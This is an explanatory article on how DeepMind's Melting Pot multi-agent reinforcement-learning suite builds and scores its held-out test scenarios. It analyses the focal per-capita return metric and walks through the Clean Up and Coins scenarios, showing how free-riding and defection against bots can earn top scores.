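# How Melting Pot's held-out tests are built and scored, and what the scores measure

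## How a test scenario is put together and scored

Melting Pot is a suite of computer games for testing how artificial agents behave around other agents. DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, published the first version in July 2021 with 21 games and about 85 tests. A second version followed in 2022, with over 50 games and over 250 tests, and the current releases build on it. The agents learn by reinforcement learning, which means they try actions, receive numerical rewards, and adjust their behaviour to collect more reward. Each game puts between two and sixteen agents on a small two-dimensional map, where they pick apples, claim walls, trade fruit or hunt one another, depending on the game. Researchers may train their agents in these games for as long as they like. The tests then place the trained agents among players they have never met.

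### Why training reward is a poor guide

An agent that learns alone faces only fixed rules, but one that learns in a group also faces other learners with their own habits. Training in Melting Pot usually lasts a billion steps, and by the end each agent has fitted its behaviour to the habits of its companions. It may collect a lot of reward and still have learned little that carries over to other partners. This is called overfitting, which means that a system does well on the material it trained on but badly on new material of the same kind. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) warn in *Melting Pot 2.0* that researchers who never test with unfamiliar agents can mistake growing overfitting for progress.

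In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) report a weakness in their own agents that the training scores did not reveal. One of their games is a version of the stag hunt, in which players collect tokens for "stag" or "hare" and then meet in pairs. Stag pays 4 if the partner also chose stag and nothing if the partner chose hare, while hare pays 2 whatever the partner does. The researchers trained some groups on individual reward and others, which they call prosocial, on the reward of the whole group. With two of their learning algorithms, the prosocial groups did about as well in training as the self-interested ones, but in the tests they fell closer to the level of an agent that acts at random. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that the prosocial agents had learned only cooperative strategies, so partners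 who defect could exploit them.

Leibo and colleagues show why this matters outside games by imagining a company that must build a fleet of self-driving cars without knowing what share of traffic the fleet will make up. Its cars may be a small minority among human drivers and rival makes, or they may sell so well that they soon become the majority. Their share may also change from day to day, for instance when a competitor recalls its cars. A fleet trained only on roads full of its own cars is prepared for at most one of these situations.

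Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in the *Melting Pot* announcement on DeepMind's site, distinguish physical variation, such as the rain and poor light a car has to cope with, from social variation, meaning changes in how other individuals behave. They consider social variation at least as important and much less studied. Melting Pot isolates it by keeping the physical environment the same as in training and changing only the co-players. This also makes tests easier to produce. Building a new physical test environment takes about as much work as designing a new computer game, but researchers can turn an existing game into a new task by changing the co-players, which they can train with the same methods as the agents under test.

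### From substrate to scenario

The *substrate* is the game world without its players: the map, objects, rules and rewards. Formally, it is a partially observable general-sum Markov game. At each step of a Markov game, the world is in some state and every player picks an action. The state and the players' actions together determine each player's reward and the probability of each possible next state. "General-sum" means that the players' rewards need not cancel out, and "partially observable" means that no player sees everything. In most Melting Pot substrates, a player sees a window of 11 by 11 squares, with nine rows in front of it and one behind, as an image of 88 by 88 pixels. Agents have to discover the rules by playing.

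Version 2.0 adds *roles*, which determine what each player can observe and do. Agapiou and colleagues define a *substrate factory*, written $F$, as a function that takes a list of roles, called the role configuration, and returns a game with one player slot per role. In *Predator Prey: Alley Hunt*, predators try to eat prey, which look for apples in a maze with dead ends. Predators run faster but tire sooner, and only prey can cross tall grass. A list of five predators and eight prey gives a game for thirteen players.

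Researchers can call the factory freely and train agents for every role it supports. They then submit a *focal population* for testing, which in practice is a handful of trained neural networks. Formally, it consists of one probability distribution over policies for each role, where a policy is a complete rule for choosing actions based on what an agent has seen and done so far.

The designer of a test then settles on a role configuration, decides which slots the focal population will fill, and picks a *background population* to supply everyone else. The background population consists of held-out bots, most of which their makers trained to have some particular habit. All of this together makes a *scenario*. One substrate and one role configuration can yield several, as in *Alley Hunt*:

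| Scenario | Focal players | Background players |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 prey | 5 predators |
| 1 | 5 predators | 8 prey |
| 2 | 1 predator | 4 predators and 8 prey |
| 3 | 1 prey | 5 predators and 7 prey |

At training time researchers know only $F$. They do not know which mix of roles will come up, how many of their own agents will be present or how the unfamiliar agents will behave. Agapiou and colleagues forbid training on the test scenarios but otherwise put almost no limits on training. They rely on researchers to respect the ban, since the scenarios are in an open-source package and anyone could train on them. Agapiou and colleagues do so themselves to obtain reference values for their baseline results.

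The 2021 version fully supported only symmetric games, in which all players have the same possible observations and actions. Version 2.0.0 added roles. It also replaced all the earlier scenarios, bots and substrates with new versions, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*, a copy of the project's release notes. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, even where a game kept its name. For example, in the eight-player version of the rock-paper-scissors game *Running with Scissors*, four focal agents faced four bots in 2021, while in version 2.0 a single focal agent faces seven.

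### Who gets the focal slots

For each focal slot, the evaluation independently draws a random policy from the focal population, so the researchers who trained the agents can't control which of them play together. Leibo and colleagues chose this design because it penalizes populations with a fixed division of labour.

The size of the penalty can be worked out for *Clean Up*, a seven-player game in which apples stop growing if nobody cleans a nearby river. If training produces two agents that always clean and five that always eat, apples keep growing during training because all seven agents play in every episode. In a scenario with four focal slots, the chance that all four draws are eaters is $(5/7)^4$, or about 26%. In those episodes, unless the bots clean the river, it gets dirty and the whole focal group runs short of apples.

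That figure assumes sampling *with replacement*, meaning the same agent can fill more than one slot. Agapiou and colleagues sampled this way when they tested their baseline agents, but sampled without replacement in training. If they had also tested without replacement, the chance of a foursome without a cleaner would have been 5 in 35, or about 14%. Sampling with replacement also means that agents can play alongside copies of themselves, which never happened in training. With seven agents and three focal slots, about 39% of episodes contain at least one duplicate.

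Leibo and colleagues accept division of labour, but they think it works best when agents take up tasks during the episode in response to what others are already doing. They advise that a population should have plenty of redundancy where specialization matters most. This makes sense for the car maker, who cannot choose which of its cars meet at a junction. It makes sense less clearly for a team that will always work together, because a stable agreement about who does what is itself a way of cooperating, and the sampling rule disrupts it. Version 2.0 reduces the penalty a little by drawing only from the agents that support the slot's role, so a predator need not know how to be prey, though any specialization within a role is still a risk.

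The evaluation fills the background slots in the same way, drawing bots by role from the background population. According to Ecosyste.ms, the software has drawn a new set of bots at the start of every episode since version 2.1.0.

### The focal per-capita return

The primary score for a scenario is the *focal per-capita return*, the mean total reward of the focal players. In the notation of Leibo and colleagues, slightly condensed, it is

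$$\bar{R}(f \mid M, c, g) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \, \mathbb{E}\left[ R_i(\pi \mid M) \right]$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $M$ is the substrate and $N$ is the total number of players in it.
- $c = (c_1, \dots, c_N)$ marks the focal slots: $c_i$ is 1 if player $i$ is focal and 0 if player $i$ is a background bot.
- $m$ is the number of focal players, that is, the number of ones in $c$.
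- $f$ is the focal population and $g$ is the background population.
- $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N)$ is the line-up of policies, with $\pi_i$ drawn from $f$ where $c_i = 1$ and from $g$ where $c_i = 0$.
- $R_i(\pi \mid M)$ is the total reward that player $i$ can expect over an episode with that line-up.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random draws of the line-up.

Since $c_i$ is 0 for every bot, the bots' rewards drop out of the sum. Agapiou and colleagues keep the same measure and make each draw depend on the slot's role. They also use $N$ for the number of focal players instead of the total number of players, which can confuse anyone comparing the two papers.

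One of the *Clean Up* scenarios has three focal players and four background players. Suppose that in one episode the focal players collect 40, 25 and 10 points, and the background players collect 5, 5, 10 and 0. The score is the focal per-capita return, (40 + 25 + 10) / 3 = 25. The mean over all seven players, about 13.6, is not used. The score would still be 25 if the focal players had kept the background players from getting any points, or if one focal player had taken all 75 points and left the other two with none.

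An evaluation repeats this over many episodes, with new draws, and averages the results. Researchers often rescale the average to compare games with very different rewards. Agapiou and colleagues also suggest secondary measures to detect side effects on the other players, such as the *background per-capita return*, which is 20 / 4 = 5 in the example.

### Residents and visitors

A scenario is in *resident mode* when focal players outnumber background players, and in *visitor mode* when background players outnumber focal players. Resident scenarios usually test whether the cooperation a population developed in training continues when a few unfamiliar players join. Visitor scenarios often test whether an agent can notice the conventions of an unfamiliar majority and act accordingly, without retraining.

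The eight-player game *Pure Coordination in the Matrix: Arena* has both resident and visitor scenarios. Players collect tokens of three colours and meet in pairs, and a pair earns the most when both partners have collected the same single colour. In one resident scenario, seven focal players share the map with a bot that sticks to one colour. Agapiou and colleagues write that this scenario mainly tests how well the focal players coordinate among themselves and whether the bot disturbs them. In three visitor scenarios, one focal player joins seven bots that nearly always choose the same colour, and it has to work out which colour that is.

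The resident and visitor scenarios are very different tests of dealing with strangers. Each focal player in the resident scenario has seven possible partners, six of them from its own population, while the lone visitor's partners are all strangers. A high resident score can therefore come mostly from cooperation among agents that practised together, with the one stranger having little effect, but a high visitor score in this game cannot. Averaging scores over both kinds of scenario hides this difference.

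The two labels depend only on the numbers of focal and background players, though, so a reader can infer little from them about what the players are doing. Scenario 1 of *Alley Hunt* is in visitor mode because five focal predators face eight background prey, but the predators have to work together to catch the prey and have no local convention to learn.

Many scenarios are in neither resident nor visitor mode because they have as many focal players as bots. In two scenarios of *Fruit Market*, eight focal farmers trade with eight background farmers, and several scenarios in the *Chemistry* games put four focal players with four bots. Leibo and colleagues called such even splits "half-and-half" mode in 2021, but Agapiou and colleagues define only the resident and visitor modes. The split is also even in two-player games, where one focal agent meets one bot. These include *Coins*, most of the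 *Collaborative Cooking* maps and all the "Repeated" matrix games. A count of the scenarios that Agapiou and colleagues describe puts roughly a third of them in two-player games. These scenarios are also among the cleanest tests of how an agent does with unfamiliar partners, since the focal agent has no familiar player to rely on and the score is its own return.

### The universalization test and its disappearance

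The 2021 version had one more kind of test, the *universalization mode*. The evaluation drew one policy from the focal population and put a copy of it in every slot, with no background population. Leibo and colleagues describe this as a way of asking "how would you like it if everyone behaved like you?" and cite research on the role of such reasoning in human moral judgement.

Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that the universalization test does not measure generalization. It involves no unfamiliar players, so researchers could easily build it into training. They included it because it helps diagnose failures, especially those caused by specialization. In *Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles*, for example, players have to keep two cycles of reactions going at once. Agents trained with OPRE, a learning algorithm designed for multiplayer games, did well there in training and in the other tests but got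 low universalization scores. Leibo and colleagues infer that some of the agents had learned specialized policies that relied on others to behave in a particular way, which can make a population efficient but also makes it fragile.

Version 2.0 drops the universalization test. Agapiou and colleagues never mention the mode, and they replaced all the first-version scenarios, including the old universalization tests. In their 2021 announcement, Leibo and colleagues listed three aims: to do well in a range of social situations, to interact effectively with unfamiliar individuals, and to pass a universalization test. Google DeepMind lists only the first two on the project's current page. Random draws with replacement sometimes fill all the focal slots with copies of one agent, but nobody scores those episodes separately. A population of specialists now shows up only as a lower average score, which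 makes the cause harder to find.

### The case for this metric

Agapiou and colleagues wanted one measure that is rigorous, easy to interpret and usable everywhere in the suite, to identify unsolved problems and rank algorithms. The range of games rules out some natural candidates, including the most obvious one for cooperation, the total reward of all players. Melting Pot includes zero-sum games, where one side gains exactly what the other loses. In *Running with Scissors*, for example, the winner of an encounter can gain up to 10 points and the loser loses the same number, so the total is zero in every episode, however well or badly the agents under test play. Leibo and colleagues did not train prosocial agents on zero-sum games because there was no group reward to increase.

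Leaving the bots out of the mean solves this, because the focal players' mean rises when they beat the bots and falls when they lose. Points that focal players win from one another still cancel out, so in a zero-sum game the score depends entirely on how they do against the unfamiliar bots. In a game of common interests, however, what focal players earn together counts in full. The weight given to familiar and unfamiliar partners therefore depends on the game.

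The drawback is that the score takes no account of what happens to the strangers. Agapiou and colleagues accept that a practical application would need further checks, so they propose the secondary measures. This omission also affects how to interpret a high score, which is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. A reading test that children can pass by looking at the pictures has little construct validity, however reliably it ranks them.

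Agapiou and colleagues say their metric assesses the ability to generalize to new social situations. This has to be broader than cooperation because the suite includes pure competition. Reading the score as a measure of cooperation with unfamiliar partners is a narrower claim that needs support from the particular scenario, because the formula counts only how much the focal players earned, not how they earned it. For example, in one scenario of *Gift Refinements*, a game in which tokens multiply when players give them away, one of the players is a bot that keeps giving whether or not anyone gives back. Agapiou and colleagues note that the focal players don't need to return its gifts.

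## Clean Up: nine sets of strangers in one game

How a focal player earns points depends on who else is playing. The nine *Clean Up* scenarios, for example, all have the same orchard and river and differ only in their bots. In some, the focal players have to work hard for everyone's benefit, while in others they score best by letting the bots do the work.

### An orchard that depends on a river

Seven players share a map with an orchard and a nearby river. A player gets 1 point for each apple they eat and no points for anything else. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate. The dirtier the river gets, the more slowly apples grow, and beyond a certain level of pollution they stop growing. Players can remove pollution with a cleaning beam, but its range is short, so they have to leave the orchard to clean. They also have a zapping beam, which removes anyone it hits from the game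 for 50 steps. Agapiou and colleagues write at one point that the apples' growth rate is "inversely related to the cleanliness" of the river, but the rest of their description makes clear that they mean its pollution.

The documentation for a third-party port of *Clean Up* lists settings that its makers say they took from the original. After step 50, one clean patch of river turns dirty with a probability of one half at each step, so players have to remove about one patch every two steps to keep the river from getting dirtier. The cleaning beam reaches three squares. The growth rate of apples peaks at 0.05, and a "depletion threshold" of 0.4 presumably means that growth stops when 40% of the river is dirty.

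A clean river is a public good, meaning everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped clean it. Suppose a player gives up 5 apples it would otherwise have eaten to spend time cleaning, and this makes 14 extra apples grow, which the seven players share equally. The group gains 14 − 5 = 9 apples, but the cleaner gets only 2 of the extra apples and ends up 3 worse off. The same is true for every player, so if all of them consider only their own reward, nobody cleans and the orchard stops producing apples.

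The Melting Pot score is the mean reward of the focal players, so in any given scenario it rises or falls with their combined reward. With $m$ focal players, the group receives $2m$ of the 14 extra apples, so one spell of cleaning by one of them changes their combined reward by $2m - 5$. That is a gain of 7 with six focal players, a gain of 1 with three, and a loss of 1 with two. The numbers are invented, but as long as the players share the apples about equally, a smaller focal group always gets back less of what its cleaning produces. With six focal players, a high score may require some of them to act against their own interest. This may help explain why only the agents trained on group reward did significantly better than random in Agapiou and colleagues' baseline runs of this game.

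### The scenarios

Agapiou and colleagues describe nine scenarios for *Clean Up*, numbered from 0. Five of them use *reciprocators*, bots that clean or eat depending on what the other players do. A "suspicious" reciprocator needs to see more players cleaning before it joins in.

| Scenario | Focal players | Bots | Mode | What the bots do | What earns the focal players most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
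| 0 | 3 | 4 | Visitor | Clean much of the time, rarely eat, ignore what others do | Eat and leave the cleaning to the bots |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | Resident | Eat and never clean | Clean all together, then go back to eat |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | Visitor | Alternate 200 steps of cleaning with 200 of eating | Clean while the bots eat, eat while they clean |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | Visitor | As in scenario 2, but eat first | As in scenario 2, without getting caught up in punishment early on |
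| 4 | 6 | 1 | Resident | Cleans when at least two others clean | Get the bot started, then keep one player cleaning beside it |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | Resident | Clean when at least three others clean | Get the bots started, then leave most of the cleaning to them |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | Resident | Cleans when at least three others clean | Get the bot started, then keep at least one player cleaning beside it |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | Visitor | Clean when at least three others clean | Clean once at the start, then eat |
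| 8 | 6 | 1 | Resident | As in scenario 4, but always cleans for at least the first 200 steps | Do enough cleaning to keep the bot at it for longer |

According to Agapiou and colleagues, apples grow best when two players clean at the same time. Any additional cleaners waste effort, because they could be eating apples instead.

Scenarios 2 and 3 use the same turn-taking strategy and differ only in how the bots begin. For the first 200 steps of scenario 3, the bots look exactly like the free riders in scenario 1. Leibo and colleagues had the same pair of scenarios in their 2021 version, with turns of 250 steps. They warn about agents that have learned something like a "grim trigger", a strategy of cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting forever. Such agents would stop cooperating with these bots before the bots took their first turn cleaning the river.

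### Altruists and free riders

In scenario 0, three focal players join four bots that clean a lot and keep cleaning even if the focal players never help. The focal players score highest by eating. Agapiou and colleagues argue that this is also the only way to maximize the total reward of all seven players, since the bots rarely eat the apples they make possible. The river needs only two cleaners, so a focal player that goes off to clean gives up apples and adds little or nothing to the supply, which lowers the focal score.

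The argument holds for total reward, but it leaves out how the players share that reward. Here the visitors take nearly all of it while the bots do the cleaning. The background per-capita return would not help much to detect this, because these bots eat few apples no matter who visits them.

Scenario 0 can reveal a population that cleans out of habit when there is no need. Agents that notice others are already cleaning and agents that never learned to clean both spend the episode eating and get a high score, so the scenario cannot distinguish them.

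In Scenario 1, three bots eat and never clean, so the four focal players have to do all the cleaning, and a population of pure eaters gets very little. Agapiou and colleagues recommend that all four clean at the same time. Apples then grow so fast that the three bots can't eat them all before the cleaners get back to the orchard. If one player cleaned steadily while the others ate, the group would share the apples with the bots the whole time.

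This is hard for self-interested agents to learn. Agapiou and colleagues trained agents directly on scenario 1, each for its own reward, and even these did no better there than agents that act at random. A fixed division of labour is also risky, because the random draw of focal players may leave out the cleaners.

The rules also allow the focal players to zap the free riders, which would stop each one from eating for 50 steps. According to the port's documentation, too much zapping reduces the number of players available to clean, but these bots never clean anyway. Agapiou and colleagues don't discuss zapping in this scenario, and whether it would raise the score depends on how much time the focal players spent on it. The score would include the apples they gained but not those the bots lost.

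A high score in scenario 1 shows cooperation only among the four focal players, who trained together. The bots are strangers to them and will not clean, whatever the focal players do. Agapiou and colleagues describe the scenario as a test of whether cooperation among the four breaks down when these bots are present.

### Bots that respond

In scenario 4 the focal players can influence what the stranger does. Six of them play with one reciprocator, a bot that cleans when at least two others are cleaning and eats otherwise. If all the focal players eat, the bot eats too and the river fills with dirt. If two of them start to clean, the bot joins in, and one of the two can then return to the orchard. The focal players benefit because the bot does some of the work and doesn't eat meanwhile.

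The focal players can still do well without understanding any of this. Suppose two of the six always clean, whatever anyone else does. The bot will join them as a third cleaner, though the river needs only two. The other four focal players still have the orchard to themselves, and they lose only what a fifth eater could have picked. Whether a population cleans probably affects its score much more than whether it recognizes a reciprocator.

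Scenario 6, with its suspicious reciprocator, is a better test of whether the focal players can adapt. Leibo and colleagues explain the difficulty using the 2021 version, in which this bot cleaned only if it saw two other players cleaning. A population might learn to keep exactly two cleaners at the river, with anyone who sees a third going back to the apples. This rule is efficient among familiar partners, but when the suspicious bot arrives as a third cleaner, one focal player leaves. The bot now sees only one other cleaner, so it leaves too, and the remaining player can't keep the river clean enough. Leibo and colleagues conclude that the focal players have to tolerate three cleaners, even though two would be ideal. Training scores would not have revealed this problem, because it comes from how a stranger reacts to agents that cooperate well with each other.

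Scenario 7 has five suspicious reciprocators and only two focal players. The bots don't clean until enough others do, but once all five have started, each sees four others cleaning, which is more than it needs, so they all continue. Agapiou and colleagues write that the focal players can then "safely free-ride", which earns them the most.

This scenario tests more than exploitation, because the focal players cannot score well with a single fixed habit. If they only eat, the bots never start cleaning and apples stop growing, and if they only clean, they collect no apples. They have to clean first, notice that the bots have taken over, and stop. The scenario therefore tests, more than scenario 0 does, whether agents can change their behaviour in response to strangers, even though the two reward the same behaviour for most of the episode.

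This doesn't show that such agents could sustain cooperation with partners that keep track of individuals. The bots respond to how many others are cleaning, not which ones. With five of the seven players at the river, the two visitors' absence doesn't change the bots' behavior. A partner that tracked individuals might stop cleaning for two players who helped once and then ate for the rest of the episode.

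The description of scenario 7 is also inconsistent. Agapiou and colleagues write that the focal population has to clean once at the start "with at least three individuals", but there are only two focal players, and the bots wait for others to begin. Either the number is wrong or the scenario works differently from how it is described. Two focal players would have been enough under the lower thresholds of the 2021 version, where an ordinary reciprocator needed one other cleaner and a suspicious one needed two. The advice for scenario 4, to keep one focal player cleaning beside the bot, also fits the old threshold of one better than the new threshold of two.

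Another possible explanation is that the bots add up acts of cleaning over several steps, so two players who each fired the beam twice would count as four. This would also explain scenario 5, where Agapiou and colleagues say that the two bots can achieve nearly ideal apple growth without help, although each has only one other cleaner in view. The published descriptions don't settle this, and a researcher who built a training partner from them could easily get the threshold wrong. The exact trigger can be found in the bots' code.

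### How the bots are made

Leibo and colleagues make their bots in three steps, which they call specification, training and quality control. In the specification step, a designer decides what the bot should do and looks for a reward that will teach it. During training, the designer can attach rewards to events that the software reports, such as one player zapping another or eating an apple. A bot that receives a point whenever it cleans will learn to clean, even though cleaning earns no reward in the real game. The focal agents face a much harder learning problem because they have only the image on their screen and the apples they eat to learn from.

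A single reward is often not enough to specify a more complicated strategy. The reciprocator in *Clean Up* has to be able to clean and eat, and to choose between them according to what the other players are doing. Leibo and colleagues build it as a *puppet bot*. They train a neural network to carry out several simple behaviours on command, and a short hand-written program decides which command to give.

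During training, the network receives a goal along with its view of the game. The goal changes at random intervals, and the network earns reward for following whichever goal is current. Inside the network there are several policies, and the goal determines how much weight each one gets:

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_{z} \alpha_z(e)\, \pi_z(a \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is what the bot has observed, $a$ is a possible action, and $\pi_z(a \mid x)$ is the probability that internal policy $z$ gives to that action. The symbol $e$ stands for the goal, encoded by the network as a list of numbers, and $\alpha_z(e)$ is the weight of policy $z$ under that goal. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Suppose two policies have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 under the goal "clean", and in some situation they would fire the cleaning beam with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1. The bot then fires with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8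 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. The network learns which mixture works best for each goal, so the designers don't assign one policy to each.

The hand-written part is a set of if-then rules. For the reciprocator in scenario 4, the rule amounts to "if at least two others are cleaning, pursue the goal of cleaning, and otherwise pursue the goal of eating". In the port, each player's observations include the number of others who cleaned at that step, which is the count the rule needs. A designer can turn an ordinary reciprocator into a suspicious one by changing the number in the rule, without retraining the network. This makes new scenarios easy to create, which helps explain why five of the nine are variations on one idea.

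The bots also have to cope with focal agents they have never met. Leibo and colleagues therefore train them alongside other bots, some of which are likely to behave like future focal agents. For *Running with Scissors*, they trained specialists in rock, paper and scissors together with bots that learned from the game's ordinary rewards.

The designers test each candidate in 10 to 30 episodes with a fixed set of other bots, usually some it trained with and some it did not, and reject it if it doesn't behave as intended. This is enough to catch a bot that has failed to learn its task, but it could miss occasional lapses. If a bot went wrong in one episode out of ten, ten episodes would show no failure about 35% of the time, and thirty episodes about 4% of the time. The tests also can't cover everything that future focal agents might do. The rule inside a puppet bot is exact, but a neural network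 has to carry it out, and an unusual crowd at the river might prevent it from doing so.

### What hand-specified bots can represent

The designers know what each bot is supposed to do, so they can work out what a good response would be and interpret a low score. A population that does well in scenario 0 and badly in scenario 1 probably relies on others to clean. One that does well in scenario 4 and badly in scenario 6 may have trouble with a partner that takes more persuading. All research groups can also test their algorithms against the same bots, even years apart.

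Leibo and colleagues mention an alternative with a long history in game theory, a competition in which research groups submit strategies and play them against one another. The strangers come from many designers and are likely to be more varied. But the result depends on who enters, and researchers can't test a later algorithm against the same strategies unless somebody has preserved them.

Designers can also specify bots with abilities that no current agent has. In *Commons Harvest: Partnership*, two players can defend a room of apples that has two entrances if each guards one and neither eats too much. Leibo and colleagues knew from earlier work that their agents had difficulty learning to trust each other in this way, so they produced reliable partners by penalizing bots during training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. The bots learned not to cross it, and each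 guarded its own entrance and took only the apples on its half.

To a focal player, such a bot looks like a trustworthy partner. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that the bots don't truly "understand" trust. This may not matter when testing whether focal agents can work with a reliable partner, since they can judge the partner only by what it does. It matters more when testing how they would get on with a partner that has its own reasons for being reliable and might change its mind. The invisible line makes the bot reliable only in the situation that the designers had in mind.

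The *Clean Up* bots have similar limits. They differ in whether they clean, when they take turns and how many cleaners they need to see before they join in. None of the nine descriptions includes a bot that zaps free riders, although the game allows it. Nor do they include one that treats players differently depending on whether they have helped, or one that gradually becomes less willing to clean after others have taken advantage of it. On the project's page, Leibo and colleagues say they designed the suite to test deception, trust and stubbornness, among other things, and other games may cover some of what is missing here. But an agent that does well in all nine *Clean Up* scenarios has been tested against only a few of the ways a stranger might respond to a dirty river.

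We also don't know how often such strangers would turn up outside the test. The designers chose the bots for the interesting problems they pose, not from a survey of how people or artificial agents behave in shared tasks. A simple average over the nine scenarios gives five-ninths of the weight to reciprocators and one-ninth to free riders. If free riders are much more common than that where the agents are used, the average will misrepresent how well the agents would do there, and it may rank two populations in the wrong order.

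The scores also depend on what the agents met in training. Leibo and colleagues point out that a population can do well only if its members, while playing one another, explored behaviour similar to that of the bots. A population in which everyone learns to eat will never produce a reciprocator by itself. But the rules forbid only training on the test scenarios, so a team could read the published description of the suspicious reciprocator and build its own version to practise with. Its agents would then have met the strategy before the test, though not the individual bots. At least one policy in the 2023 contest was closely adapted to this kind of bot, getting it to clean and then going off to eat.

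Leibo and colleagues expect the tests to improve as researchers turn newer and more capable agents into bots. That would widen the range of strangers and make them harder to prepare for. The bots would also be harder to understand, since a designer can state the best response to a bot that follows a rule about counting cleaners, but perhaps not to one that has learned its own way of dealing with others.

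## Coins and Prisoner's Dilemma: when defection earns the top score

In *Coins*, a two-player game that Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced in 2017, an agent that takes advantage of a generous partner raises its own score but lowers the pair's total. This differs from *Clean Up*, where Agapiou and colleagues can argue that it is best for the whole group when focal players leave the work to generous bots, because the bots hardly eat.

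### Two colours of coin

Two players move around a room where coins appear at random places. Each coin has one of the two players' colours, with equal probability. A player gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin has the partner's colour, the partner loses 2 points. A player cooperates by picking up only coins of its own colour and defects by picking up every coin.

Suppose that 100 coins appear, 50 of each colour, and that two equally fast players share evenly any coins they both want. If both cooperate, each gets 50 points. If both defect, each gets 50 points for picking up 25 coins of each colour, but loses 50 because the partner takes 25 coins of its colour, so each ends with 0. If only one defects, it gets 75 points, from all 50 coins of its own colour and 25 of the partner's, while the cooperator gets 25 points for its remaining coins and loses 50, ending with −25.

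| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Focal agent cooperates | Agent 50, partner 50 | Agent −25, partner 75 |
| Focal agent defects | Agent 75, partner −25 | Agent 0, partner 0 |

A *best response* is whatever earns a player the most, given what the others do. Defecting is the best response to a partner who always cooperates (it earns 75 rather than 50) and to one who always defects (0 rather than −25). Yet both players earn less when both defect than when both cooperate. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

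With one focal agent and one bot, the focal per-capita return is the agent's own total. An agent that exploits a cooperator therefore scores 75, and the partner's −25 is not counted. Each coin the agent takes from a cooperator earns it 1 point and leaves the partner 3 points worse off, 2 from the penalty and 1 from the coin the partner would have picked up.

### Seven partners

In each of the seven *Coins* scenarios, the focal agent meets a different kind of bot. The last column gives the behavior that Agapiou and colleagues say maximizes the focal score.

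| Scenario | Bot | What sets off retaliation | Retaliation | Top-scoring behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either a cooperator or a defector | Nothing | None | Defect |
| 1 | Generous reciprocator | 3 coins of the bot's colour within 150 steps | Defects for 150 steps | Cooperate |
| 2 | Harsh reciprocator | 1 coin of the bot's colour | Defects for 100 steps | Cooperate |
| 3 | Generous strong reciprocator | 3 coins of the bot's colour within 150 steps | Spite for 75 steps, then defects for 75 | Cooperate |
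| 4 | Harsh strong reciprocator | 1 coin of the bot's colour | Spite for 50 steps, then defects for 50 | Cooperate |
| 5 | Cooperator | Nothing | None | Defect |
| 6 | Defector | Nothing | None | Defect |

A spiteful bot goes for the focal agent's coins first. This also hurts the bot, because it leaves coins of its own colour for the agent to take. In the 100-coin illustration, if each player took only the other's colour, both would finish at 50 − 100 = −50, compared with 0 under ordinary mutual defection. The bot in scenario 4 stops being spiteful only if the agent has stopped taking its coins, and it returns to cooperation only if the agent still isn't taking them.

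Retaliation makes cooperation the better choice by a wide margin. Suppose ten coins of each colour appear every 100 steps, and the agent takes one of the harsh reciprocator's coins in scenario 2, then takes only its own. The stolen coin earns it 1 point. Over the next 100 steps, the bot takes half of the agent's ten coins. The agent earns 5 points from the other half and loses 10 for the coins taken, so it gets −5 points instead of 10. Counting the 1 point it gained, the theft leaves it 14 points worse off.

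Under the rule Agapiou and colleagues describe, an agent could take two of a generous bot's coins in every 150 steps without ever provoking a response. This would add a few dozen points at most in a typical episode, provided that the detours didn't make the agent miss coins of its own. Agapiou and colleagues say the agent does best in scenarios 1 and 3 by taking only its own colour, but the highest score would go to an agent that also takes as many of the bot's coins as the rule allows.

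Episode length also matters, because a threat of retaliation works only while there is time left to carry it out. An episode of *Coins* lasts at least 300 steps. Agapiou and colleagues write that it then has a 0.05% chance of ending in every further 100 steps, which would make the average episode about 200,000 steps long. They probably mean a probability of 0.05, or 5%, which gives an average of roughly 2,300 steps.

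### How four kinds of agent would fare

The table below extends the 100-coin illustration to show how different policies would compare across the seven scenarios. It assumes that the bot in scenario 0 is equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector, and it ignores the short periods before an agent or a bot reacts and the extra losses from spite. The "reciprocating" agent cooperates with anyone who cooperates and defects against anyone who defects. The "best-responding" agent does the same but exploits partners who never retaliate.

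| Scenario | Always cooperates | Always defects | Reciprocates | Best-responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (either) | 12.5 | 37.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 1 to 4 (reciprocators) | 50 | about 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 (cooperator) | 50 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| 6 (defector) | −25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of the seven | 33.9 | 16.1 | 39.3 | 44.6 |

The agent that always defects scores well below the others, so *Coins* as a whole doesn't favour unconditional defection. Four of the seven bots retaliate, and if fewer did, the order could reverse. With only one retaliating bot and the same three other scenarios, the defector would average about 28 and the unconditional cooperator about 22.

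The best-responding agent beats the reciprocating one by 5.3 points, entirely by exploiting cooperators in scenarios 0 and 5. The two agents behave identically against the four bots that retaliate. If cooperation means giving up some gain to spare the partner a larger loss, the best-responding agent never cooperates, because it leaves the partner's coins alone only when taking them would lower its own return.

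The focal score can't distinguish these two motives in scenarios 1 to 4, but the background per-capita return distinguishes the two agents in scenario 5. The reciprocating agent leaves its partner with 50 points, while the best-responding agent leaves its partner with −25. This secondary measure was of little use with the altruistic bots in *Clean Up*, but in *Coins* it directly measures the harm to the partner. Both returns are best read as raw points, because random play scores so low in *Coins* that rescaled scores are misleadingly high.

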